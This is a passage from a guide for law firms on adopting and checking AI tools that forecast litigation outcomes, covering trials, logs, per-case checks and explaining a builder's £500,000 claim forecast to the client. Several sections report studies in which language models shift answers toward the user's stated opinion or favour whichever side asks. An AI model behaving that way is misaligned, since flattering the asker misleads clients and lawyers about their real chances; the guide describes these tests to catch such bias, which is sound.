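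Suppose instead that there were 20 such cases and claimants won 11. The win rate is almost the same, at 55% instead of 56%. But the expected number of wins is 14 and the standard error is about 2.0, so 11 wins is only about 1.5 standard errors low. If the forecasts were sound, claimants would still win 11 or fewer of the 20 cases about one time in nine, so this evidence alone would give the firm little reason to reject the tool.

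Detecting smaller faults takes far more cases. If claimants' true win rate is 65% in cases where a tool predicts a 70% chance of winning, the firm would need about 340 such cases for the gap to reach two standard errors. Few firms have that many similar cases with a clear winner.

Dividing the cases into many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If a firm checks 20 groups and the tool is sound in all of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will look as bad as 28 wins in 50. A poor result in one group is a reason to test that group again on fresh cases. These calculations are also valid only if the cases are independent. Fifty claims about the same faulty product may all depend on one ruling, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single case.

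### Who is responsible for what

The rules in England and Wales set out who is accountable but don't require any particular person to run a trial. According to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA)'s warning notice, a firm's managers are jointly responsible for its compliance, supervisors are accountable for work done through others, and the compliance officer for legal practice must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm follows the rules. A firm also can't delegate accountability to its IT team or a supplier, according to the SRA's 2023 report. The division of work below is one reasonable arrangement.

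| Step | Person responsible | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which uses to permit | A named partner | Evidence that accuracy varies by case type; judgment about where to draw the line |
| Running the trial and retests | A lawyer or analyst who did not choose the tool | Evidence for hiding results and using later cases; judgment about the size of the trial |
| Recording versions and supplier notices | The practice manager | Evidence that an update can make forecasts worse |
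| Logging forecasts and overrides | The supervising lawyer on each case | Judgment |
| Reviewing the log and withdrawing the tool | The named partner, with the compliance officer | Arithmetic for the warning signs; judgment about how to respond |

### Permitted uses

A firm should approve a tool for particular types of case, because a good average can hide poor results in some types. Li and colleagues found that each model's scores varied far more between subjects than the Claude models' overall scores varied from one another. No subject was the easiest for every model. A firm's approvals might look like this.

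| Case type | Trial result | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invoices | Better than the base rate in 80 cases | A starting point for the merits assessment |
| Professional negligence | Unclear after 20 cases | A comparison, once the lawyer has recorded an estimate |
| Claims under a new statute | No comparable cases | None |

The firm should also rule out some uses, such as automatically rejecting a client or issuing a claim because of a forecast. Lera and colleagues conclude that lawyers have to rely mainly on legal judgment when a model's forecast for a dispute is very uncertain. Business and property disputes were among the hardest to predict in their American data, so the firm has good reason to be strict about using forecasts in them.

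### Updates and retesting

A supplier can change a model without any visible change on screen, so the record of each forecast needs to include the model version, the date, the settings and the exact instructions. The Law Society of Ireland recommends reviewing a vendor at least once a year and whenever the product or the firm's use of it changes materially. The Law Society's *Buying new technology*, written for England and Wales, advises having the people who will use a product help test it. These users may notice a change before the supplier announces it.

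A newer model can forecast worse than its predecessor. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly but measurably worse than Claude Opus 4.1 on the same questions, with an average Brier score 0.009 higher. On 34 questions about geopolitics, the score rose from 0.102 to 0.229. That sample is small, and none of the questions concerned a firm's cases, but the result shows that a small overall change can hide a large one in a single subject. The newer model did worse even though its later training cutoff gave it more opportunity to learn the answers.

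After an update, the firm should run both versions on the same fixed set of cases and compare the results case by case. It should also test them on fresh cases, because the new version's training data may include outcomes from the fixed set that the old version's did not. Until the new version passes, lawyers should keep using the old one or, if the supplier no longer offers it, stop using the tool.

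### The log of forecasts and overrides

A firm should log every forecast, including those the lawyer accepted, because it can't work out how well the tool performs from overrides alone. Each entry should include the event being forecast, the tool's version, the tool's percentage, the lawyer's estimate before seeing that percentage, the final figure, the reasons for any difference and, once known, the result.

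The firm can then score the overrides. In the supplier's invoice dispute, the tool gave the supplier a 70% chance of winning and the solicitor advised 50%. The override reduces the squared error from 0.49 to 0.25 if the supplier loses, and increases it from 0.09 to 0.25 if the supplier wins. One case proves nothing about the solicitor's judgment, but the average change in error over 40 overrides may show whether the firm's lawyers improve the forecasts or make them worse.

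No published study seems to have tested whether keeping such a log leads to better advice. The log is also least useful for checking the forecasts that clients followed. When a client settles because of a low forecast, nobody finds out whether the client would have won.

### Withdrawing the tool

The firm should decide its grounds for withdrawal before it starts using the tool, while nobody depends on it. It should suspend use at once if the supplier changes the model without notice or can't account for client data. If a new statute or leading judgment changes the law for one type of case, the firm need only suspend the tool for that type.

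A firm should be more patient with poor forecasts. A result like 28 wins in 50 justifies suspending the tool for the affected cases and testing it on new ones, while 11 wins in 20 justifies closer checking and a larger sample. If the tool still does no better than the base rate after a reasonable number of cases, the firm has no good reason to keep it for merits advice. The partner who withdraws it should use the log to find live cases in which the advice relied on its forecasts, starting with those where the client has an offer open for acceptance.

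## How should a lawyer check a single forecast?

A tool that has passed a firm's trial can still give a bad forecast for a particular case. To catch this, the lawyer writes down an estimate before seeing the tool's figure, then checks the facts entered, the comparable cases, the base rate and the effect of changing each important fact. A language model needs a few more tests. The lawyer then adjusts for evidence the tool did not have and settles on a range. Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure on litigation forecasts, but studies support several of the steps, and the rest follow from how the tools work.

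Suppose the claimant in the £500,000 claim is a builder who did extra work on a warehouse, and the defendant denies agreeing to pay for it. The defendant has offered £240,000, and the break-even probability is about 62%. The tool gives the builder a 70% chance of winning.

### Writing an estimate first

Before anyone runs the tool, the solicitor writes down a percentage, the event it describes, and the main reasons for and against it, so that the tool's forecast doesn't anchor the estimate. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that an AI's predictions made up roughly half the weight of people's final judgments. People moved towards the predictions whether or not the system was accurate, and time pressure strengthened this effect. A solicitor whose client has until five o'clock to accept an offer therefore has more reason than usual to spend ten minutes on an independent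 estimate.

A lawyer's own estimate will probably favour the client. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) used a classroom exercise in which American law students were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as judges in an insider trading case before a mock Supreme Court. In most classes, they learned their roles no more than 40 minutes before predicting the outcome. Over 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The students playing judges fell in between. Reminding some of the advocates to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

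Writing down the weaknesses of the case may help more than a reminder. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which listing weaknesses removed the bias and the deadlock it caused in negotiations. But in a study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, practising lawyers who listed reasons they might fail were just as overconfident about their own cases. The solicitor shouldn't assume that the list has corrected the percentage. The list is still useful because the solicitor can check whether the tool's inputs include each weakness.

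### Checking the facts and the comparable cases

The solicitor next checks the details entered into the tool against the documents on the file, including the court, type of claim, sum, stage of the case and parties. The solicitor also checks which event the tool is forecasting. If the software extracts these details from documents itself, the solicitor checks what it extracted. If the product needs only a case number, there is little to check beyond whether it has found the right case and the right motion.

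A written account of the dispute needs more care. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of language models in legal consultations, found that models could adopt the client's version and then build legal support for it. The solicitor should therefore write "the builder says the site manager agreed to pay, and the defendant denies it", and include the documents that help the defendant.

Next, the solicitor reads the closest past cases. In the model built by Lera and colleagues, the results of similar earlier cases influenced the forecast most, so poorly chosen comparisons could make it badly wrong. Suppose the tool lists the ten cases closest to the builder's, and claimants won seven. The solicitor reads them and finds that three of the seven winners faced no defence. In the remaining seven cases, claimants won four. Seven cases are far too few to justify replacing the 70% with 57%, but the solicitor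 now has a specific reason to doubt the higher figure.

The solicitor must apply the same test to winning and losing cases. Frenkel and Stark (2016), in *Improving Lawyers' Judgment*, explain that a partisan role can affect what people want to find out and what they predict. A lawyer acting for the builder may easily find reasons why each losing case was different and accept the winning ones without checking them. Deciding what makes a case comparable before reading the results reduces this risk. If the tool can't show its comparable cases, the lawyer can look for some independently.

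### Comparing the forecast with the base rate

A lawyer can compare the forecast with the base rate to see how much the particular facts changed it. The comparison is easiest in odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. If claimants win 60% of disputes over extra building work, the starting odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The tool's 70% forecast means odds of about 2.33. The facts of the builder's case therefore multiply the odds by about 1.6, an increase that one good document could justify.

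If the base rate were 20%, the starting odds would be 0.25, and the details of the case would have to multiply them by more than nine. Some evidence is that strong, such as a signed agreement to pay, but the solicitor should be able to identify it. A forecast equal to the base rate also needs checking. Raina and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 tended to predict the most common result, so the tool may have given the usual answer without using the facts that make this case different.

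### Changing one fact at a time

The solicitor can find out what the forecast depends on by changing one fact, rerunning the tool and then restoring the fact. The results for the builder's claim might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Change | New forecast | What the solicitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the signed site instruction | 51% | The forecast depends heavily on this document, so its authenticity matters |
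| Change both parties' names | 70% | The names have no effect, as they should |
| Move the date of the work so that the claim is out of time | 69% | The tool has hardly used a fact that could defeat the claim |

The last row doesn't make the 70% forecast wrong if the builder sued in time. The tool's training data may have included very few late claims. But the solicitor now knows to assess any argument about time limits without the tool.

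This test shows what changes the tool's forecast, which may not be what would sway a judge. It can also produce a case that makes no sense, for instance if the solicitor removes the site instruction but leaves in a letter that quotes it. Some tools don't allow the test. With a court statistics tool, the nearest equivalent is to change one filter and see how far the percentage moves.

### Extra tests for a language model

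A language model can give different answers to the same request, so one answer isn't enough. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 questions from American appeals in which the judges had disagreed. They asked three leading models from 2024 which party should win, asking each question 20 times in the same words and with settings meant to remove randomness.

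| Model | Questions on which its answer changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46% |

A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighted the arguments differently each time. A lawyer who read only one answer could not have known from it that the next might favour the other side.

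Newer models may be more consistent, but that doesn't make them accurate. Claude 3.5 changed its answer least often and still did only slightly better than a coin toss on these hard questions. Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either, because pairs of models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, far more often than any of them agreed with the court. Three chatbots that all predict a win for the builder are therefore not three independent forecasts.

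The solicitor can borrow a method from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which tests whether a model changes its answer to suit the user. The researchers asked each question in three neutral wordings, five times each. If the answers were consistent, they asked five more times with the user stating the opposite opinion. In one example, they asked whether someone was wrong not to tip when collecting food. The model answered "no" in 14 of 15 neutral runs, but "yes" in four of the five runs where the user said the person was wrong.

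For the builder's claim, the solicitor would first put the neutral wordings to the model, then repeat them with "I act for the builder and think the claim is strong" added. Only the answers to the neutral wordings can serve as a forecast. The other answers show how easily the model's answer moves towards the user's opinion.

Neutral runs also help the solicitor interpret the earlier test of changing one fact. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares the effect of rewording a probability as a gain or a loss with the ordinary variation between repeated answers, and the solicitor needs to make the same comparison. If identical requests produce forecasts from 62% to 74%, a five-point drop after removing a document may just be ordinary variation.

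A solicitor can also test a forecast by asking for it from each side, first for the builder's chance of winning as the builder's lawyer, then for the defendant's as the defendant's lawyer. If there are only two possible results, the answers should add up to about 100%. If the model gives the builder 70% and the defendant 55%, it has favoured whoever was asking. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) ran a similar test with pairs of accounts of the same personal dispute, one from each side, and counted how often a model told both people that they were not at fault.

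The lawyer should avoid giving the model a side when asking for the forecast itself. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) warns that a model given a role such as defence attorney may leave out relevant information that doesn't suit the role. A better request sets out the facts, the legal issue and each side's arguments, and asks who should win. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of prompt for its simulated judges.

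Asking for the forecast again from the other side's position will miss a model that favours claimants whichever side asks. All the models tested in *DRAssist* (2025) favoured the complainant in disputes over internet domain names. A model with that bias could give the claimant a 70% chance of winning and the defendant 30%, which add up to 100% as they should. Only testing the model on past cases would reveal the bias.

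The solicitor should read the model's reasons, but only to look for mistakes. In the tests by Raina and colleagues, predictions with fuller reasoning were no more accurate. Checking the references wouldn't have exposed the wrong predictions, because every paragraph number the model cited was real. But a careful reader could catch an error like the one in a Turkish case, where the model relied on a local court's finding even though a higher court had overturned it.

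### Adjusting for evidence the tool has not seen

The solicitor now lists the evidence the tool did not have, such as a witness interview or an unfiled document. Suppose the builder's files contain an email from its site manager saying, "We'll have to absorb the cost of this one." The email suggests that nobody had agreed to pay for the extra work, though the manager may just have been pessimistic.

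The solicitor judges that such an email is half as likely to exist in a case the claimant wins as in one the claimant loses. The rule for adjusting the forecast is

New odds = old odds × (share of won cases with such evidence ÷ share of lost cases with such evidence)

The tool's 70% probability is equivalent to odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Multiplying these odds by one half gives 1.17. The solicitor then converts the new odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, which gives 1.17/2.17, or about 54%.

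Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 claims with a 70% forecast, the claimant should win 70 and lose 30. If 20% of the won cases and 40% of the lost ones include an email like this, that makes 14 wins and 12 losses. The builder's case is one of these 26, so the claimant's chance of winning is 14 in 26, or about 54%.

This changes the advice. At 70%, continuing the case was worth £290,800 on average, so the solicitor would have advised refusing £240,000. At 54%, it is worth only about £193,200, so the builder does better on average by accepting.

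The figure of one half is the solicitor's own judgment, and no database will supply it. But it needn't be exact. The new probability falls below the break-even point whenever the email is less than about 69% as likely in a won case as in a lost one. The solicitor can therefore judge whether the email is at least that damaging, which is easier than judging exactly how damaging it is.

The adjustment works only for evidence that the 70% doesn't already reflect. If the tool has read the defence, lowering the forecast because the defendant denies agreeing to pay would count the denial twice. A second email in which the manager repeats the remark adds almost nothing, but halving the odds again would cut the builder's chance to 37%. The solicitor could also count the first email twice by entering it into the tool, running it again and then halving the new odds. The new forecast may already include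 the email's effect, so it replaces the manual adjustment.

Evidence that is as common in won cases as in lost ones has a ratio of one and leaves the odds unchanged.

### Settling on a range

The adjustment that produced the 54% figure was rough, which a single number doesn't show. If the email could be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds as likely in a won case as in a lost one, the builder's chance of winning is between 44% and 61%. Continuing the case is then worth between about £132,000 and £236,000, so the offer is better across the whole range.

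The tool's own figure is uncertain too. If it could reasonably have been anything from 65% to 75%, the range widens to between 38% and 67%, and its top is now above the break-even probability. The advice is less certain but still favours accepting. Refusing the offer would gain the builder about £31,000 on average at the top of the range and cost the builder about £141,000 at the bottom.

When a case depends on several points, the lawyer can estimate a range of probabilities for each. Heavin and Keet describe a method used by the mediator Michael Palmer, who makes low, medium and high estimates for each thing the claimant has to prove and averages them. In their example, estimates of 90%, 92% and 97% average 93%. If the points are independent, multiplying the averages gives the overall chance of proving them all. If the lawyer also keeps the low and high estimates, the widest range shows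 which point they are least sure about.

### When the lawyer and the tool disagree

A disagreement between the solicitor's estimate and the tool's matters most when the two fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability. If the break-even probability is 60%, for example, a solicitor's estimate of 55% and a tool's estimate of 65% support opposite advice, even though they are only ten points apart.

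When the tool's forecast differs from the solicitor's own estimate, the solicitor should first compare the assumptions behind the two figures. For example, the tool may be forecasting whether the claim will survive an early application to dismiss it, while the solicitor was estimating the chance of winning at trial. Once the solicitor knows the cause, they can often narrow the gap by correcting one of the figures.

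If no cause appears, a second lawyer's view is worth having. In *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts* (Jacobson, Dobbs-Marsh and colleagues, 2011), pairs of law students and pairs of experienced trial lawyers estimated real jury verdicts. Seeing a partner's estimate made their own more accurate, but they gave it too little weight, and the experienced lawyers gave it even less than the students did. Requiring each pair to agree on a joint figure also improved accuracy, and most of the benefit remained when they later gave individual estimates. The first extra opinion helped most, so a firm doesn't need to consult a whole committee.

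The second lawyer should work from the papers without seeing the solicitor's figure or the tool's. Ideally, this lawyer has had no part in the case, since Spamann's results suggest that even a short time on one side distorts a prediction. Afterwards the two lawyers compare their reasons and try to agree on a figure.

Averaging the lawyer's and the tool's figures can hide an error. If the tool gives an 80% chance of surviving an early application and the solicitor gives a 40% chance of winning at trial, the average of 60% isn't an estimate of either chance. Even when both forecast the same event, averaging may make the forecast less accurate. If a well-tested tool gives 80% and the lawyer gives 50% but has no information the tool missed, averaging them to 65% loses much of the tool's advantage. Jacobson and colleagues found that averaging more people's estimates improved accuracy, but those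 people were all estimating the same verdicts. A firm shouldn't average by default until it has used its log of past forecasts to check whether averaging would have beaten both the tool and its lawyers.

### Grounds for setting a forecast aside

Sometimes no adjustment can rescue a forecast. The lawyer should give it no weight in any of these situations.

- The tool forecasts a different event, and nobody can work out the chance of the relevant one from it.
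- Someone entered an important fact wrongly and can't run the tool again.
- The closest past cases don't involve the legal issue that will decide this one.
- A statute or leading judgment has changed the law since the tool's data ended.
- A language model's neutral answers fall on both sides of the break-even probability, or changing an irrelevant detail such as a name moves them substantially.
- A fact that the tool has not used almost decides the case, such as a missed deadline for suing.

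A very uncertain forecast is a milder case, because it is still useful as a warning that the result is hard to predict.

Neither the client's nor the lawyer's dislike of a figure is a reason to set it aside. A lawyer who rejects a forecast for a good reason goes back to the base rate and the estimate written at the start.

### The file note

The file note should let another lawyer reconstruct the advice without asking the person who gave it. For the builder's claim, it might contain the following.

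| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event forecast | Judgment for the builder for £500,000 |
| Estimate before seeing the tool's figure | 65%; good site instruction, weak evidence of who agreed to pay |
| Tool's forecast | 70%, with the date, version, settings and a copy of everything entered |
| Checks | Read ten comparable cases; three winners faced no defence |
| Evidence not entered | Site manager's email; half as likely in a won case (range one-third to two-thirds) |
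| Final figure | 54%, with a range of 38% to 67% after allowing for error in the tool's figure |
| Effect on the advice | Accept £240,000; break-even probability 62% |
| Second lawyer | Name, independent estimate and any disagreement |

The firm can copy the figures into its log of forecasts and overrides. Recording the lawyer's estimates from before and after seeing the forecast lets the firm measure the tool's influence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this as a standard design in research on AI advice, in which people make a prediction, see the AI's, and then decide. A solicitor who begins at 50%, sees 70% and finishes at 60% has moved halfway towards the tool's forecast, and should explain why in the note.

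### When to run the forecast again

The lawyer should make a new forecast when something happens that could change the chance of winning, such as an important new document, a witness who withdraws, an amended claim or defence, a ruling on a central issue, a change of judge, or a new leading case. An update to the tool is also a reason to run it again, provided the firm has tested the new version.

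A new offer usually changes the break-even probability but not the forecast. If the defendant raised its offer to the builder from £240,000 to £280,000, the break-even probability would rise from 62% to 68%, but the builder would be no more likely to win. The solicitor only needs to check that nothing else has changed since the last forecast.

Heavin and Keet criticise lawyers for delaying any risk analysis until they have all the information they can get, for example until after discovery. An early forecast with a wide range is more useful than none, because the client is already spending money. The lawyer should keep every result, because rerunning the tool after each disappointing answer and saving only the best one produces a forecast that is too favourable.

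### Matching the effort to the stakes

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how likely the check is to change the advice and how much the client would lose without it. Missing the site manager's email would have led the builder to refuse an offer worth about £46,800 more than continuing the case. If one thorough check in ten finds a problem of that size, each check is worth about £4,700 on average, which pays for several hours' work. In a £5,000 claim, with the other amounts scaled down in proportion, each check is worth only about £47.

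Even in the small claim, the solicitor should write down an estimate, confirm which event the tool forecasts, check the facts entered, and ask what evidence is missing. These steps may take only a few minutes. Reading ten past cases and asking for a second lawyer's view make sense in a larger claim, or when the forecast is close to the break-even probability. If the break-even probability is 62% and the tool gives 95%, only a serious error would change the advice, so the solicitor can concentrate on checking for one.

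Money isn't the only measure of the stakes. A £5,000 claim may decide whether someone keeps their home.

### Telling real checking from sign-off

A signature on the file note doesn't show that anyone questioned the forecast. If the lawyer's final figure matches the tool's, a reviewer can't tell whether the lawyer relied on the tool or reached the same view independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers can't tell whether someone relied on an AI when the person's initial decision matched the AI's advice. A reviewer learns more from cases in which the lawyer's initial view differed from the forecast.

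The reviewer can start with the times recorded on the file. If the lawyer saved the "independent" estimate two minutes after the tool produced its forecast, it may not have been independent. Initial estimates that are always within a point or two of the tool's over 40 cases are also suspicious, as are notes that repeat the same sentence, such as "forecast reviewed and considered reasonable", without mentioning a document or a past case.

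Asking the lawyer a few questions is often a quicker way to find out whether they checked a forecast than studying the records. A lawyer who has checked the builder's forecast can say which fact affected it most, which past case was closest, and what evidence would change the advice, while one who has only signed the note will probably struggle to answer without reopening the file.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. On this definition, a lawyer who accepts every forecast from an accurate tool is merely complying with it, even if most of the forecasts are right. Frequent overrides don't prove that a lawyer is checking well either, because someone who changes every forecast by ten points isn't distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones.

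Live cases take too long to show whether a lawyer can check a forecast reliably. A firm can find out sooner by planting faults in practice files made from closed cases. It might enter the wrong court, leave out a damaging letter or use a forecast of the wrong event. A lawyer who normally catches four faults out of five has less than a one in 100 chance of missing three in a row, so three straight misses suggest that the lawyer is less reliable than that. The firm should also mix in sound files, because a lawyer who rejects those too has not shown that they can tell sound files from faulty ones.

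## How should the forecast be explained to the client?

A lawyer should explain a forecast as one part of the advice, alongside the evidence the tool never received and the money the client stands to gain or lose. A client who hears only a percentage will probably give it too much weight. Some clients also bring their own forecast from a chatbot, and an opponent may be able to obtain the conversation that produced it.

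### Why clients give the number too much weight

A percentage looks exact. A client who hears "70%" can't tell that a slightly different set of past cases might have given 65% or 75%, or that nobody has tested the tool on this type of claim.

The figure also seems to come from a neutral source. A solicitor has fees to earn and opinions about the case, while software appears to have neither, even though a vendor chose its data and the solicitor may have typed in the facts. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Logg and colleagues in which people followed advice on forecasts and estimates of quantities more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. The paper also cites medical studies in which people trusted advice less if AI had been involved, so a lawyer can't assume every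 client will trust a forecast more because it came from software.

Clients may hear "70%" as "we will win", particularly after two years of feeling they are in the right. A lower figure can also mislead. In the builder's claim, refusing the £240,000 offer makes sense on these figures only if the chance of winning is above about 62%. The solicitor's final estimate was 54%, but the builder could easily take that to mean the odds are in his favour and he should go on.

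### How people read probabilities

According to Heavin and Keet, many lawyers avoid percentages and use phrases such as "a good chance" or "unlikely". These phrases sound more modest, but the lawyer and the client may understand them very differently. Sherman Kent, a senior American intelligence analyst, gave an early example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His office had reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

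*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how readers in 24 countries understood phrases that the United Nations climate panel uses with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the panel's. A lawyer can likewise put the number beside the phrase, as in "slightly better than even (about 54%)".

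People misunderstand numerical forecasts too. For *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked people in five cities what such a forecast meant. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time, and the second most common was that it would rain over 30% of the area. Clients could similarly take a 70% chance of winning £500,000 to mean that they will receive about £350,000. Nobody seems to have tested this with litigation clients, but a lawyer can prevent the mistake by saying that out of 100 claims like this one, about 70 would win the full amount and 30 would get nothing.

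The client's choice can also depend on the starting point from which gains and losses are described. In *Gains, Losses, and the Psychology of Litigation* (1996), Rachlinski assigned people the role of claimant or defendant in a lawsuit with the same odds and stakes for both. Most of the claimants, who were choosing between gains, preferred to settle, while most of the defendants, who were choosing between losses, preferred to go to trial. A builder who regards the £500,000 as already his may see a £240,000 offer as a loss of £260,000 and gamble to avoid it. The lawyer should therefore measure every result from the same point, preferably the money the client has now.

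### The study of lay preferences

Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments, with 288 people in total, that provide the best direct evidence on how the public responds to legal advice from a language model. They gave 18 short questions about English traffic, planning and property law to ChatGPT-4o and to three lawyers. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each.

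| Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who did not know the source | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 78 others who did not know the source | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 50 who knew the source | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who didn't know who had written the advice preferred ChatGPT's to lawyers' by a small margin. People who knew showed no significant preference. In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have identified the lawyer's 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

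The study didn't check whether the advice was right, so it can't show that people preferred worse advice. One of the published examples shows how that could happen. A man asked about his father's ticket under "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and explained what the law prohibited. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to a different statute, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and noticed that the man hadn't made clear what his father had been driving. A reader without legal training could easily find ChatGPT's answer more confident.

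ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (an average of 124 words, against 170) and used more difficult language. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they didn't test this. None of the questions asked for a forecast, and lawyers rarely advise in a single paragraph. The experiments still give solicitors a reason to tell clients which parts of the advice came from the software and which from a person.

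### What the client should be told

Formal Opinion 512 requires American lawyers to consult the client when an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision. In England and Wales, the Law Society's principles on legal technology go further in one respect. Legal Futures' *Law Society* reports that the principles advise solicitors to explain in plain English why and how they are using AI and what its risks and limitations are, and to get the client's informed consent first.

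Before deciding on an offer, the client should know that the lawyer used a prediction tool, what kind of past cases it compared with this one, and what important evidence it lacked. The lawyer should then say whether they agree with the tool's figure and, if not, give a specific reason, because the client can't question a phrase like "in our professional judgment". A range shows how uncertain the estimate is, but the lawyer should give a recommendation with it, or the client may pick the end that suits them.

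The lawyer should explain the cost of losing at least as fully as the chance of losing, because clients know roughly what they are claiming but many have no idea what they would owe the other side. The lawyer should also make clear that the client decides whether to settle and may have good reasons to reject sound advice. Heavin and Keet cite the legal scholar Alice Woolley's view that a lawyer should explain the weaknesses of the advice and the arguments against it, so that the client can decide how to proceed.

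Here is a poor paragraph about the builder's offer.

> "We have run your claim through our AI litigation platform, which has analysed thousands of comparable cases. Following our review, your chance of success is 54%. This is below the 62% required to justify proceeding. You should therefore accept the offer of £240,000."

The paragraph's figures are correct, but it doesn't tell the builder that the software gave 70% or why the solicitor disagreed. It uses the software's authority to support a number that mostly depends on the solicitor's view of one email. It also makes the decision look like the result of a calculation and leaves out what the builder would have to pay if they lost. A better version might read as follows.

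> "The defendant has offered £240,000. We recommend that you accept, but the decision is yours. We think your chance of winning is only slightly better than even, at about 54%, though it could be anywhere from 38% to 67%. If you go on and win, you should end up about £472,000 better off than you are now. If you lose, you will receive nothing and have to pay about £132,000 in further costs, both ours and the defendant's. We used software that compares your claim with past building disputes, and it estimated your chance at 70%. We think that is too high. The estimate did not take into account your site manager's email about absorbing the cost, and some of the winning claims the software found were undefended. Before you decide, please tell us whether your business could afford to lose £132,000."

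The second version is more than three times as long, which is a drawback for a client who dislikes reading letters. The solicitor could put the first five sentences in the letter and explain the software at a meeting. If the solicitor has to cut something, it should not be the £132,000 figure.

### Whether to show the raw output

Lawyers can tell a client the tool's figure without handing over the software's report. One argument for sharing the report is that the client may notice mistakes. The builder was there during the work and might see that someone had entered the wrong date for the site instruction. Openness also protects trust, because a client who refuses an offer on the lawyer's advice, loses, and then discovers a 35% forecast on the file will want to know why nobody mentioned it.

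On the other hand, the report may anchor the client to a figure the lawyer has already found wrong. A chart with "70%" in large type is easier to remember than a paragraph about a site manager's email. The report may also define "win" in a way a lay reader would miss. A client who has a copy may forward it to a relative or upload it to a chatbot for a second opinion, which can endanger its confidentiality.

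The objections are mostly about timing and explanation, and the lawyer can deal with both. The lawyer should always tell the client the tool's figure if it affected the advice or differs enough from the lawyer's own to support a different decision. Early on, the lawyer can show the client the list of facts entered into the tool, so that the client can correct it, and keep the full report until the client has read the advice. After that, there is little reason to refuse a client who asks for the report. Experiments by Schneiders and colleagues slightly support labelling the source, since people's preference for ChatGPT's advice disappeared when they knew who had written it, but the statistical evidence that the label made the difference was weak.

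### Asking the client to explain the risk

The simplest way to find out whether a client has understood is to ask them to describe the choice in their own words. Clients usually answer yes to "Do you understand?", so the solicitor could instead say, "I want to check that I've explained this properly. If your business partner asked you tonight what happens if you refuse, what would you tell them?"

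If the builder replies, "We'll probably get about £270,000," he has mistaken a 54% chance of winning for 54% of the claim. If he replies, "We're more likely to win than lose, so we should carry on," he has forgotten the costs. He doesn't need to remember the 54% to give a good answer, such as, "It's close to a coin toss. If I win I'll have £232,000 more than they're offering, and if I lose I'll be £372,000 worse off than if I'd taken it."

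Doctors use the repeat-back method before operations. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), a randomised trial, Fink and colleagues found that patients who had to repeat back what they had been told understood it slightly better. No one seems to have tested the method on settlement advice. Asking a client to do the same takes only a few minutes, and the answer is worth recording on the file because it is better evidence of understanding than a signature.

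### Consumers, companies and insurers

Corporate clients usually want more detail than individuals do. The commercial lawyers and in-house counsel whom Heavin and Keet interviewed said clients wanted careful risk assessments, and vague phrases often fell short of their expectations. The Law Society drew a similar distinction in its principles, Legal Futures reports: a homebuyer may only want to know that the purchase will go through, while a company may need to know more about a piece of software before approving its use.

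An insurer with its own analysts may ask for the tool's version, the comparable cases, a calibration table and the separate probabilities behind the final figure. It can combine this information with results from its own claims, which may be a better reference class than anything the law firm has. The lawyer should ask which product the insurer uses, because if both forecasts came from the same vendor's data, their agreement is little extra evidence that they are right.

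Clients can rely too much on a forecast even when it is explained in detail. An in-house lawyer may copy "54%" into a spreadsheet for the finance director and leave out the range, so a corporate client needs a short summary that keeps the main caveat when forwarded. An individual can't spread the risk over many claims as an insurer can, so the lawyer should spend more time on what losing would do to that person's savings or home.

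The builder's case shows why "business client" is too broad a category. A small company may have no analyst and may depend on this one payment, so it needs the same explanation as a consumer. Asking who will decide and what they can compare the forecast with is more useful than relying on the type of client.

### When the client brings a chatbot's forecast

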